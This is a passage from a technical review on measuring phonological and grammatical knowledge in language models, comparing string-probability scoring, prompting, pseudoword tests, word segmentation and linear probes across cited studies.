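All 17 models scored above chance by string probability, and this method clearly beat prompting in the small ones. But the three best results came from prompts that asked the model to choose between the two sentences. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3 per cent with one such prompt, far above its score by probability. Pasternak suggests that models seldom put a word in bold or capitals unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as output and comparing them is noisy. In a prompt, the formatting is part of the input, so the model doesn't have to produce it.

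He tested this explanation by replacing the normal formatting with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". String-probability scores fell further than forced-choice scores, and the number of cases in which a forced-choice prompt significantly beat string probability rose from five to twelve. This matters for phonology because test items often contain transcriptions or invented words that a model would rarely write.

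A forced choice can also mislead because a model may keep giving the same letter, whichever sentence it labels. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. Each model had to say whether sentence A or sentence B was correct, and then answer again with the order reversed. A model that picked letters at random would choose the same sentence both times in about half the pairs. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 per cent of pairs, because they nearly always gave the same letter.

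The score of the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 depended heavily on the scoring method. The model chose the same sentence in both orders for 19 per cent of the pairs, and it was right every time. For the other 81 per cent, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Asking each question once, in a random order, and recording the chosen letter would have given a score of about 60 per cent. Babarytskyi and colleagues averaged the model's preference for the correct sentence over both orders, which gave 84.6 per cent. Scoring by string probability gave 80.1 per cent.

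A constant preference for one letter would by itself leave the average score near 50 per cent, because it helps the correct sentence in one order and hurts it equally in the other. It therefore cannot explain the 84.6 per cent, which they dismiss as a product of that preference. The model's answers must have contained a good deal of information about the sentences, although little of it showed in the letters the model chose.

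Four models chose the same sentence in both orders at least 60 per cent of the time. All four had been trained to follow instructions, and no model without that training reached 60 per cent, whatever its size. In three of the four, the scores from prompts and from probabilities did not differ significantly. The fourth, a smaller Gemma 3 model, got 10.4 per cent of the pairs right only when scored by probability and 6.9 per cent only when prompted.

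In one test, string probabilities missed most of what a model could report about a standard Ukrainian form when prompted, the reverse of the problem Hu and Levy warn about. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name when addressing someone, so Oleh becomes "Olezhe", but models tend to give the plain name a higher probability. Lapa, a model adapted to Ukrainian and trained to follow instructions, preferred the standard form in only 58 per cent of these pairs by string probability. When prompted, it scored 98.6 per cent on the whole test. These forms make up 300 of the 1,444 pairs, so even if all its errors were among them, it got at least 93 per cent of them right.

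Lee and Wang (2026), in *Probability versus Prompting*, used minimal pairs to test models on politeness in Hindi and Korean, and found a clear advantage for string probabilities over prompts. In both languages, a polite form in one part of a sentence can require a matching form later. The polite Hindi word for "you", *āp*, for example, takes a different verb form from the familiar *tum*. Larger models tested by prompt did no better than smaller ones tested by probability. This comparison changes both the model and the method, so it is weaker evidence about the method than a comparison within one model, but it suggests that prompting still works less well than probabilities for some languages and patterns.

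### From grammar to sounds

Goriely and Buttery's objection to PhonologyBench rests on Hu and Levy's argument. Hu and Levy make a point about how to interpret failure and claim that direct measurement works better, but only the point about failure is easy to apply to PhonologyBench.

A wrong answer is as ambiguous in phonology as in syntax. Llama 2, for example, got the "cabin" sentence wrong because it made a mistake in addition. PhonologyBench is more exposed to this problem than Hu and Levy's prompts, because it requires the model to write out a transcription, a total or five rhymes, while Hu and Levy only compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Hu and Frank consider producing an answer more demanding than choosing one from a list.

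The term "metalinguistic judgment" fits some of these tasks better than others. People have to learn to write transcriptions and count syllables, and someone who can't read still has a complete sound system. Giving a rhyme on request is closer to ordinary language use, though the model still has to know what "rhyme" means.

To show that a direct measurement would do better, one first has to find a suitable measurement. For grammar this is often easy, because writing shows the difference between "has" and "have". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain when comparing the two sentences works. On their account, a writer begins with a message $m$ and normally puts it into words correctly, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ makes a mistake, which could be any of $K$ kinds. Let $s$ be the correct sentence and $s'$ the same message with one mistake. Under their assumptions, the probabilities are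 roughly

$$P(s) \approx P(m)(1-\varepsilon), \qquad P(s') \approx P(m)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{K}$$

and dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \approx \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

If two sentences have the same message, the probability of that message cancels out in the ratio of the sentences' probabilities, so the ratio depends only on the mistake. In one example where the messages differ, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people write about one moon much more often than about several.

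The choice between "an hour" and "a hour" meets the condition, since both phrases express the same message and the article shows in writing how the next word begins. Rhyme doesn't meet it, because changing the rhyming word also changes the message. A couplet that pairs "night" with "kite" may suit a poem better or worse than one that pairs it with "cake" for reasons unrelated to sound. For syllable counts and transcriptions, the obvious strings are statements such as "'Musical' has three syllables" or a dictionary entry for "brass". A model could give these a high probability because it has read similar statements, so they test explicit knowledge about language, just as a prompt does.

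Comparing the probabilities of strings that don't match can mislead, as an experiment outside phonology shows. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) studied the inference that people draw from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". The direct measurement compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". Across 6,000 such items, the direct measurement scored below the prompts in nearly every condition, and in the Qwen2 models it scored very low while some prompts came close to full marks. But the sentence counted as correct has an extra word, "not", and each additional word generally lowers a string's probability. People also seldom write down an inference they expect the reader to make. The low scores may therefore reflect a poor choice of strings rather than a failure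 to draw the inference.

Even when the strings are well matched, the researcher must still choose how to score them. The special Ukrainian forms of address tend to take slightly more tokens than the plain names. When Babarytskyi and colleagues divided each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens, the score of Lapa's base version on these forms rose from 56 to 95 per cent, although the model and the sentences were the same.

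Goriely and Buttery argue that models trained on pieces of ordinary spelling cannot be used to study how phonological units are represented. They avoid the lack of suitable strings by training new models on phonetic transcriptions, so that each prediction is about a phoneme. This makes the probabilities much easier to interpret, but they come from different models, so they can't show whether GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet had learned more about syllables than its answers on PhonologyBench suggest.

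### Do answers draw on the same knowledge?

Step 1 of the argument treats an answer as a report on something the model has learned, which assumes that the model uses the same knowledge to answer questions as it does to make ordinary predictions. Song and colleagues tested this assumption. If a model can introspect, its answers about grammar should match its own string probabilities better than another model's. But two models with similar training will give similar probabilities, so a model's answers could match its own probabilities well without any introspection.

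They therefore compared each model with others of varying similarity, including versions trained in the same way from different random starting points. For each sentence pair, they measured how strongly a model preferred one sentence, both by the probabilities it assigned and by its answers to prompts. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with the probability-based preferences of every model, including itself. If a model could introspect, its prompted preferences would correlate with its own probability-based preferences more strongly than its similarity to the other models predicts.

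Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of very similar models, and even within a single model the correlation was weak, never above 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word, which included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result. They acknowledge that failing to find introspection doesn't prove it is absent, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

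All the models did better than chance on grammar by both methods, so an inability to answer the questions can't explain the result. The two methods tended to fail on different items. Agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right on 90 per cent of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 per cent. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about 86 or 87 per cent.

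This fits Kim and Lee's suggestion that a model may learn to choose between "a" and "an" and to describe a word's opening sound without connecting the two. If so, a wrong answer may accurately reflect what the model has learned about describing sounds, which is separate from, and poorer than, the knowledge behind its predictions. The fourth step of the argument still holds for the knowledge behind those predictions. By the same reasoning, a right answer is also limited evidence, because a model that describes the silent "h" correctly might not use that fact when it chooses an article.

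### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky drew what is now a standard distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, illustrates the distinction with the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran". Most people get lost in it, but it is grammatical, and with time and a pencil they can work out who did what. Linguists therefore attribute the difficulty to limited memory, not to a gap in the reader's knowledge of English.

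Katzir denies that language models have a distinction between competence and performance. Hu and Levy quote his 2023 claim that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". They take his reason to be that a model's parameters and the preceding text completely determine its probabilities. The model doesn't get tired or distracted, so extra time wouldn't help it recover from an error. In the 2026 lecture he still describes models' errors as errors of competence.

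Hu and Levy take no position on whether models need the distinction between competence and performance, but they suggest how it could apply. A model's string probabilities would correspond to competence, and its responses to prompts would correspond to performance. A model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but gives the wrong word when asked, would have the competence but fail in performance.

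Katzir is right that a language model has no separate store of grammar that its ordinary computation fails to consult, but his claim that more resources don't help is hard to maintain. Hu and Levy point out that models can correct errors after seeing examples or writing out their reasoning. *Phun-Bench* gives a clear example from phonology. GPT-4o often failed to recover a disguised idiom in one step, but rarely failed at either half of the task alone. Its parameters were the same in both tests, but in the one-step test it had no written intermediate result to work from. Having one seems to help the model much as a pencil helps a person with Katzir's sentence.

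Models can also fail because of the form of the input or the required answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which a tokenizer may split into "str", "aw" and "berry". A model may get a question about the word's letters wrong because it receives these pieces instead of separate letters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

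Hu and Levy's proposal has the opposite weakness, because string probabilities depend on more than competence. They also depend on how common a message is, how long the sentence is and how often people break the rule in writing. Katzir similarly objects that models only output probabilities, while people can tell a correct but unlikely sentence from a common mistake. The later analysis by Hu, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues partly answers him, because a difference in probability can reveal grammatical knowledge if the two sentences express the same message. But this makes string probability one source of evidence about competence, which is a weaker claim than saying that competence lies in the probabilities.

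Pasternak compares the difference between string probabilities and prompts to the difference between producing and understanding speech. A string probability measures how likely the model is to write a sentence, while a prompt gives it a sentence to interpret. He argues that there is no more reason to treat one ability as the model's real knowledge of language than the other. This view fits the results of Song and colleagues better than the idea of a single store of competence that prompts sometimes fail to reach.

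Some researchers look for grammatical knowledge in the hidden states instead. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that string probabilities do not. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) adds that a probe supports such a claim only if it detects grammaticality itself, and not merely that one sentence is more probable than the other.

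## Comparing the probabilities of sound sequences

A common likelihood test of phonology pairs a real word with a pseudoword, an invented word that could pass for a real one, such as "hello" with "lello". The test comes from psychology, where people see both items and pick the real word.

### From probabilities to a score

For a model that predicts from left to right, the log probability of a string $s$ with units $u_1, \dots, u_n$ is a sum:

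$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

This is the earlier product formula in logarithms, which are easier to work with because the probabilities of long strings are tiny. The units can be phonemes, letters or tokens, and each term with its sign reversed is the surprisal of that unit. The model gets a pair right if

$$\log P(\text{word}) > \log P(\text{pseudoword})$$

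Its score is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

The usual correction for length divides the sum by $n$. Another, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), also allows for rare units. It first subtracts the log probability that the string would have if each unit simply occurred at its overall frequency $P_f$:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_f(u_i)}{n}$$

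These corrections can reverse a result. All the numbers in the following example are invented, and the vowel of "vague" counts as one phoneme.

| | "vague" /veɪɡ/ | "sannet" /sænɪt/ |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of each phoneme in turn | −4.0, −3.0, −2.0 | −3.0, −2.5, −2.0, −2.5, −1.0 |
| Sum | −9.0 | −11.0 |
| Sum divided by number of phonemes | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Log probability from overall frequencies alone | −13.0 | −14.0 |
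| SLOR | 1.33 | 0.60 |

The model gets this pair right when we use the plain sum. Dividing by length gives "sannet" the higher score, because its five phonemes are more predictable on average than the three in "vague". SLOR puts "vague" ahead again, because it corrects for the rarity of /v/ and /ɡ/. No correction is best for every purpose. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR was a poor predictor of how acceptable people find a sentence, although an earlier study had found it the best predictor.

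Researchers can avoid most of this problem by pairing items with the same number of phonemes. But the problem can return in ordinary text models, because the tokenizer may keep the real word whole and split the pseudoword into several tokens.

Models such as BERT, which fill in blanks, need a different formula because they use the text on both sides of a gap. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens. The result is the pseudo-log-likelihood:

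$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(u_i \mid \text{all the other units of } s)$$

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this formula gives inflated scores to words outside the model's vocabulary, which the tokenizer splits into pieces. If only one piece of "hippopotamus" is hidden, the model can easily guess it from the rest of the word. Their corrected version also hides the later pieces of the same word. They found that the choice of formula affects results even for closely matched pairs.

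Left-to-right models have a different problem with word endings. In many of them, including the GPT family, the tokenizer marks where a word begins but not where it ends. The probability of the token for "hour" may then include cases where the word turns out to be "hourglass". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) corrects for this by including the probability that a new word starts next. When Pimentel and Meister recalculated two earlier analyses this way, the measurements changed significantly but the conclusions did not.

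### Why most of these tests use phoneme language models

In ordinary spelling, a word and a pseudoword differ in their letters as well as their sounds. A model that assigns a higher probability to "sending" than to "monding" may have learned only how English words are spelled. Researchers therefore usually test phoneme language models, which are trained on phonetic transcriptions, so that the two items differ only in sound. Some of these models use a tokenizer, so a token can be a short sequence of phonemes.

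A model trained on phonemic transcriptions is given much of what an ordinary model would have to learn from spelling. In IPA, "night" and "kite" end in the same symbols, while a model trained on spelling has to learn that "-ight" and "-ite" sound alike. A good score therefore shows that a pattern can be learned from sequences of phonemes, but not that an ordinary model has learned it from spelling. The transcriptions are also more uniform than speech, because a program usually produces them from spelling, which removes differences of accent and gives a word much the same pronunciation every time.

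### Real words against pseudowords

In *BabySLM*, Lavechin, Sy and colleagues (2023) compared a phoneme model with a model that learned from sound recordings. They took their test words from transcripts of American children's conversations. A program called Wuggy generated several pseudowords for each word, with a similar syllable structure. For "cookie", these included "kootie", "koonie" and "roodie". To prevent a model from succeeding just by knowing which phonemes and pairs of phonemes are common, the researchers balanced the number of pseudowords that were more probable than the real words by those counts against the number that were less probable. This left more than 90,000 pairs of a word and a pseudoword, covering 18,000 words.

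Their phoneme model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, trained on transcriptions of 128 hours of talk between parents and children, about 1.2 million words. It got 75.4 per cent of the pairs right. The speech model, trained on the audio of the same conversations, got 56.8 per cent, which the researchers describe as close to chance. The speech model had to find its own units in the sound, so much of the phoneme model's success depended on having the phonemes from the start. The phoneme model began to do better than chance after about 150,000 words, and after that each doubling of the data raised its score by roughly the same number of percentage points.

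In *Small Language Models Also Work With Small Vocabularies*, Bunzeck, Duran and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the same 100-million-word collection, written once as letters and once as phonemes, with one character per token. The letter model chose the real word in 99.0 per cent of pairs and the phoneme model in 68.2 per cent. BabyLlama, a larger model that uses ordinary subword tokens, got 69.0 per cent.

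The gap between the letter model and the phoneme model is hard to interpret because they were tested on different pseudowords. For "drunk", the letter model's alternative was "blunk", while the phoneme model's was /frʌŋk/. Bunzeck and colleagues generated the two sets separately so that a made-up spelling would not sound like an existing word. Transcription errors may also have hurt the phoneme model, since the conversion program got 5.8 per cent of the words wrong in a small sample. The researchers add that written text contains clues to structure, such as punctuation, that a transcription lacks.

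They also trained classifiers to tell from each model's internal representation of a sentence whether the sentence contained a rhyme. BabyLlama scored highest, at 92.5 per cent, followed by the letter model at 88.5 and the phoneme model at 85.0. So a model can do poorly at recognising words while its internal states contain information that correlates with rhyme. However, the test had only 200 sentences, all written by ChatGPT. In the printed examples, the rhyming sentence has a comma in the middle and the other doesn't, so the classifiers for the two models that read spelling may have relied partly on punctuation.

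Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, gave the spelling version of the test to ordinary text models. They used 1,000 common and 1,000 rare words, and presented each item in three ways: after a single space, in a sentence where the real word belonged, and in a sentence where it didn't. The results for common words, in per cent, show how much the context matters:

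| | After a space | In a fitting sentence | In an unfitting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 66.6 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 87.5 | 97.7 | 76.6 |
| Letter-by-letter Llama, 0.5 million parameters | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.0 |

Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that subword models depend on context to recognise words. In a sentence where "sending" fits, a model can assign "monding" a lower probability because the context makes "sending" more likely. This difference is weak evidence about whether the model treats "monding" as a possible English word.

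The scoring may explain part of the weakness after a space. Bunzeck and Zarrieß averaged over tokens, which is the length correction from the worked example. If "sending" is one token, its score is the log probability of that token with nothing before it to make it likely. If "monding" splits into "mond" and "ing", the easily predicted "ing" raises its average. Because common words are more likely to be single tokens, this would also explain why one GPT-2 model with subword tokens got 35.6 per cent of the common words right but 79.1 per cent of the rare ones.

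### Word boundaries in unbroken speech

Spot-the-word tests need convincing pseudowords, and Wuggy can generate them in phonetic form for only three languages. To test more languages, Goriely and Buttery used word segmentation, which needs only utterances with marked word boundaries. Spoken words run together without gaps, so a child has to work out that "whatdoyousee" is four words. If a model has learned which sounds tend to follow one another within words, its predictions should become less certain where a word ends. Only a few phonemes are likely after the first sounds of "what", but many words could follow the whole word.

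They trained small GPT-2 models on phonetic transcriptions of speech from children's surroundings in 31 languages, including Basque, Cantonese, Farsi, Quechua and Welsh. They removed the word boundaries but kept the markers for the ends of utterances. For the main comparison, they trained a model with 400,000 parameters on about 20,000 words of each language. They also trained larger models for the languages with enough data, up to a model with 19 million parameters trained on about 5 million words of English.

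At each position they calculated four quantities:

- the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next phonemes;
- the surprisal of the phoneme that came next;
- the rank of that phoneme in the model's list of predictions;
- the probability that the utterance ended there.

They then placed a boundary wherever one of these quantities peaked, exceeded a threshold, or rose by more than a certain amount from the previous position. The peak method can't place boundaries at two adjacent positions, so in "can I help you" it missed the start of "help", which comes right after the one-phoneme word "I".

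Goriely and Buttery scored the results using F1, which combines the share of placed boundaries that are correct with the share of real boundaries found, on a scale from 0 to 100. They reported the best of the twelve combinations for each model. The right baseline is an untrained model, which places boundaries more or less at random. Its score ranged from 20 in Quechua to 55 in Cantonese, mainly because of word length. Quechua words average 6.2 phonemes in these transcripts and Cantonese words 2.4, and a random guess is more often right when words are short. An F1 score of 55 would therefore be far above the baseline in Quechua but no better than the baseline in Cantonese. In all 31 languages, the trained models did significantly better than the untrained ones.

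The probability that the utterance ended was often a better cue than prediction error. It gave the best result in 17 of the 31 smallest models, 12 of the 17 in the next size up and 8 of the 11 in the size above that. Every utterance ends at the end of a word, so the training data contained many examples of the sounds that come before a word boundary, which helped this cue somewhat.

Goriely and Buttery also trained linear probes to tell from a model's final hidden states whether a phoneme was the last in its word. They used equal numbers of word-final and other phonemes, so guessing should be right 50 per cent of the time. But probes on untrained models scored between 51 per cent in French and 68 per cent in Italian. Four vowels end 84 per cent of the Italian words, so a probe can do well just by recognising those vowels. Probes on trained models again did significantly better than those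 on untrained models in every language. Their accuracy improved as the training text grew from about 20,000 to 180,000 words and changed little after that.

Goriely and Buttery take successful segmentation as a sign of implicit phonological knowledge. The results show that the models had learned more than the frequency of each phoneme. But speech to children repeats the same words constantly, and if a model had memorised "what" and "you" as fixed sequences, its predictions would also become less certain where those words end. The probe's training and test sets had no words in common, but all of the words could have appeared in the language model's own training data.

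Goriely and Buttery also used these cues to build tokenizers for phonetic text. A model with ordinary byte-pair encoding, taken from *From Babble to Words* (2024), scored 71.2 per cent on BabySLM's word test. With the same training procedure, a tokenizer based on entropy raised the score to 81.3 per cent, and one based on the probability of an utterance boundary raised it to 84.4. So dividing the phonemes into tokens differently can change the score by 13 points.

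### When the pseudoword sounds more like a word

"Plation" isn't an English word, but it sounds more like one than "gestalt" does. The patterns by which a language combines sounds are called its phonotactics. A model could pass a spot-the-word test by choosing whichever item fits these patterns better, without having learned any words. BabySLM balanced its words and nonwords to prevent this, but only for single phonemes and pairs of phonemes.

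Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, checked sequences of three. They gave each item $w$ a score based on how often each phoneme $\phi_i$ follows the two before it in English words:

$$S(w) = \sum_i \log P(\phi_i \mid \phi_{i-2}, \phi_{i-1})$$

The real word had the higher score in 70.3 per cent of 17,706 BabySLM pairs, so a program using only these three-phoneme patterns would come close to the 75.4 per cent of Lavechin and colleagues' phoneme model.

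They then built a stricter test by pairing words and pseudowords with the same number of phonemes. In 2,129 pairs, the scores were also nearly equal, as with "pencil" and "blaver", both at −18.7. In another 2,000 pairs, which they call Inverted, the pseudoword scored higher, as with "plation" at −13.2 and "gestalt" at −39.9. If these scores are natural logarithms, "plation" is about 400 billion times more probable than "gestalt", based on three-phoneme patterns.

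Ku and Pierrehumbert trained eight BERT models, each on 10 or 100 million words in one of four formats: ordinary spelling, plain phonemes, phonemes with marks for phrase breaks, and phonemes with marks for both breaks and rising or falling intonation. They scored all pairs by pseudo-log-likelihood. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the real word scored higher.

| Training text | Matched, word is one token | Matched, word is several tokens | Inverted |
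|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, spelling | 99.1 | 76.8 | 49.9 |
| 10 million words, phonemes | 94.2 | 81.9 | 50.6 |
| 10 million words, phonemes and breaks | 94.8 | 79.9 | 48.9 |
| 10 million words, phonemes, breaks and intonation | 93.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |
| 100 million words, spelling | 98.0 | 81.3 | 49.6 |
| 100 million words, phonemes | 98.8 | 80.1 | 39.6 |
| 100 million words, phonemes and breaks | 98.2 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
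| 100 million words, phonemes, breaks and intonation | 97.9 | 80.7 | 42.1 |

The first column of results is weak evidence about sound, because almost any model gives a word a high probability if the word is a single token in its vocabulary. Ku and Pierrehumbert treat the last column as decisive and conclude that the scores depend more on how familiar a sound sequence is than on whether it is a word, and that earlier results of this kind are partly artefacts. More training made the problem worse for the phoneme models, perhaps because they learned the typical sequences more thoroughly.

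The results support "partly" but not a stronger claim. In the matched pairs with words of several tokens, three-phoneme patterns give almost no help, but the models chose the real word about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the Inverted pairs so that a phoneme model using only three-phoneme patterns would get every one wrong, so 50 per cent is the wrong baseline for them. Even the lowest score in the table, 39.6 per cent, means that in about two pairs out of five something outweighed the real word's very large disadvantage on these patterns. This could be memory of the words themselves, knowledge of longer sound patterns, or an effect of the tokenizer.

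Other features of the test may have lowered the Inverted scores. Words with very unusual sound sequences, such as "gestalt", are often rare, so the models had few chances to learn them. Ku and Pierrehumbert also used the original pseudo-log-likelihood, which Kauf and Ivanova found to inflate the scores of unfamiliar words that the tokenizer splits. Both the rarity of the real words and this scoring method would favour the pseudoword. Each model comes from a single training run, and the models trained on more text were also larger, so the effect of the extra text is uncertain.

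Word-likeness is a confound in a study of vocabulary but part of what a study of phonology measures, since phonotactics belongs to the sound system. A score of 75 per cent on BabySLM is poor evidence that a model has learned thousands of words, but fairly good evidence that it has learned which short sequences of sounds are typical of English. A simple table of counts can also capture which sequences are typical. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) reports a similar result for grammar, where simple baselines readily matched models trained on as much text as a child might hear. To show that a neural network has learned more than local patterns, a benchmark should report the score of a three-phoneme model alongside the network's.

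### Grammar, frequency and meaning in one number

Critics of string probabilities make this complaint more broadly, arguing that a single number can't separate grammar from frequency and meaning. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that eight models gave to ordinary grammatical sentences with those they gave to rarer grammatical sentences, ungrammatical sentences, and sentences that were odd in meaning or in context. They conclude that probability is not a reliable stand-in for grammaticality.

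Related words can also make an absurd sentence probable. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that models can give a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence with "explorer" as the last word. Only an explorer could give a ticket, but brakes are more closely related to cars. Under certain conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance on such pairs.

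Hu and colleagues reply that their account of messages and mistakes predicts such results. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap in probability when their messages differ. When two sentences share a message, the difference in their probabilities should follow people's acceptability judgments. They confirmed both predictions on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences.

The reply is less helpful for spot-the-word tests, because "lello" has no message to share with "hello". A model may give "hello" a higher probability partly because people often greet each other, just as it may give "gestalt" a low probability because people seldom need the word. In Bunzeck and Zarrieß's study, all the Pythia models did better on common words than on rare ones when the word stood alone, which fits this explanation.

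*surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating probabilities from different models as interchangeable. In a test of predicting the last word of a sentence, the final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but GPT-2's predictions changed sharply near its last layer, while Pythia's developed gradually across layers. This difference matters mainly for claims about how a model represents sounds, rather than which strings it makes probable, because two models with the same score on a likelihood test may have reached it in different ways.

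### Sound symbolism in ordinary text models

Few likelihood tests examine sound in models trained on ordinary spelling. One is Kim and Lee's experiment with "a" and "an" before invented tokens. Another appears in *大規模言語モデルの音象徴ベンチマーク* ("A sound symbolism benchmark for large language models") by 稲垣, 神藤 and 高道 (2026). Sound symbolism is a link between how a word sounds and what it means. For example, many English words that begin with "gl-", such as "glow" and "glitter", have to do with light.

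The researchers wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 43 such beginnings and endings, with the help of a language model. One pair consists of "The bright glenthor shines at night" and the same sentence with "sprenthor". If the model has learned the link, the sentence with "glenthor" should be more probable. But the log probability of the whole sentence has three parts:

$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \log P(\text{left}) + \log P(\text{word} \mid \text{left}) + \log P(\text{right} \mid \text{left}, \text{word})$$

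The first part covers "The bright" and is the same in both sentences. The second depends on how probable the invented word itself is, and so again on how word-like it is. Only the third shows whether "glenthor" makes "shines at night" more likely than "sprenthor" does.

In a check with a GPT-2 model, the scores for whole sentences correlated at 0.856 with the scores for the invented words alone, across the beginnings and endings. When the researchers used only the third part, the correlation fell to 0.113. The same method could help in other tests of sound if the two strings continue with the same words after the tested item.

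With this scoring, five versions of Pythia, Qwen and Llama averaged between 54 and 56 per cent, where chance is 50. English speakers chose the expected sentence in 60.5 per cent of cases. The human figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only the 22 beginnings and endings on which people had done best, and with just 100 answers for each, some will have scored well by luck.

The averages also hide strong preferences in both directions. The five models chose the expected sentence in 80 to 85 per cent of pairs for the ending "-oil", but in only 32 to 39 per cent for "-ip". "Oil" is itself a word, so its high score may have nothing to do with sound. A model could learn even the link between "gl-" and light from spelling alone. The researchers also trained three GPT-2 models on the same text in different forms. The model trained on phonemes averaged 53.8 per cent, slightly below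 the 56.3 per cent for the model trained on letters, so direct access to the sounds gave no advantage.

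## Reading phonology from hidden states with a linear probe

String probabilities are of little use for testing what ordinary text models know about rhymes or syllable counts, because it is hard to find two strings that differ only in rhyme or only in syllable count. Linear probes don't need such pairs. Liao and Shi trained them on six models for three tasks modelled on PhonologyBench: recognising rhymes, transcribing words and counting syllables.

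### From words to a score

The syllable task shows the whole procedure:

1. Liao and Shi drew 2,000 words at random from those that appear both in a list of 10,000 frequent English words and in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. The dictionary gave them each word's syllable count.
2. They fed each word to a model and recorded the hidden state of the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole word.
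3. They fitted a regression that predicts the count from the hidden state, using 80 per cent of the words.
4. They scored its predictions for the other 20 per cent.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 for ten random divisions of the words and at six depths, from the embeddings to the last layer, and did the same with a control.

If $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, the predicted count is $\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$, where $\mathbf{w}$ contains one weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$ and $b$ is a constant. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

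$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the training words, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, the regression could fit every training word exactly and still predict new words badly, because a hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,600 training words.

For a yes-or-no property such as rhyme, logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability:

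$$P(\text{rhyme} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

The score for rhyme is the share of test pairs that the probe classifies correctly. For counts, Liao and Shi report R-squared, which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. It is not the share of correct answers. If three words have one, two and three syllables and the probe predicts 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, R-squared is 0.84, even though all three predictions round to the correct number.

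### When the probe does the work

A probe trains on correct answers, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Each word has a different hidden state, so a large enough probe could memorise the pronunciation that goes with each one. It might even do well on new words, because embeddings contain a good deal of information about spelling. With thousands of training words, a powerful probe could recover a word's letters and learn that a final "e" is usually silent. The phonology would then be in the probe and not in the model, which is the main reason for keeping probes simple.

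Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For comparison they built a control task, in which they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

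$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags and 71.2 per cent of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could have reached much of that score by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes an example of this, in which a probe learns that "walk" is a verb without detecting anything about its role in the sentence.

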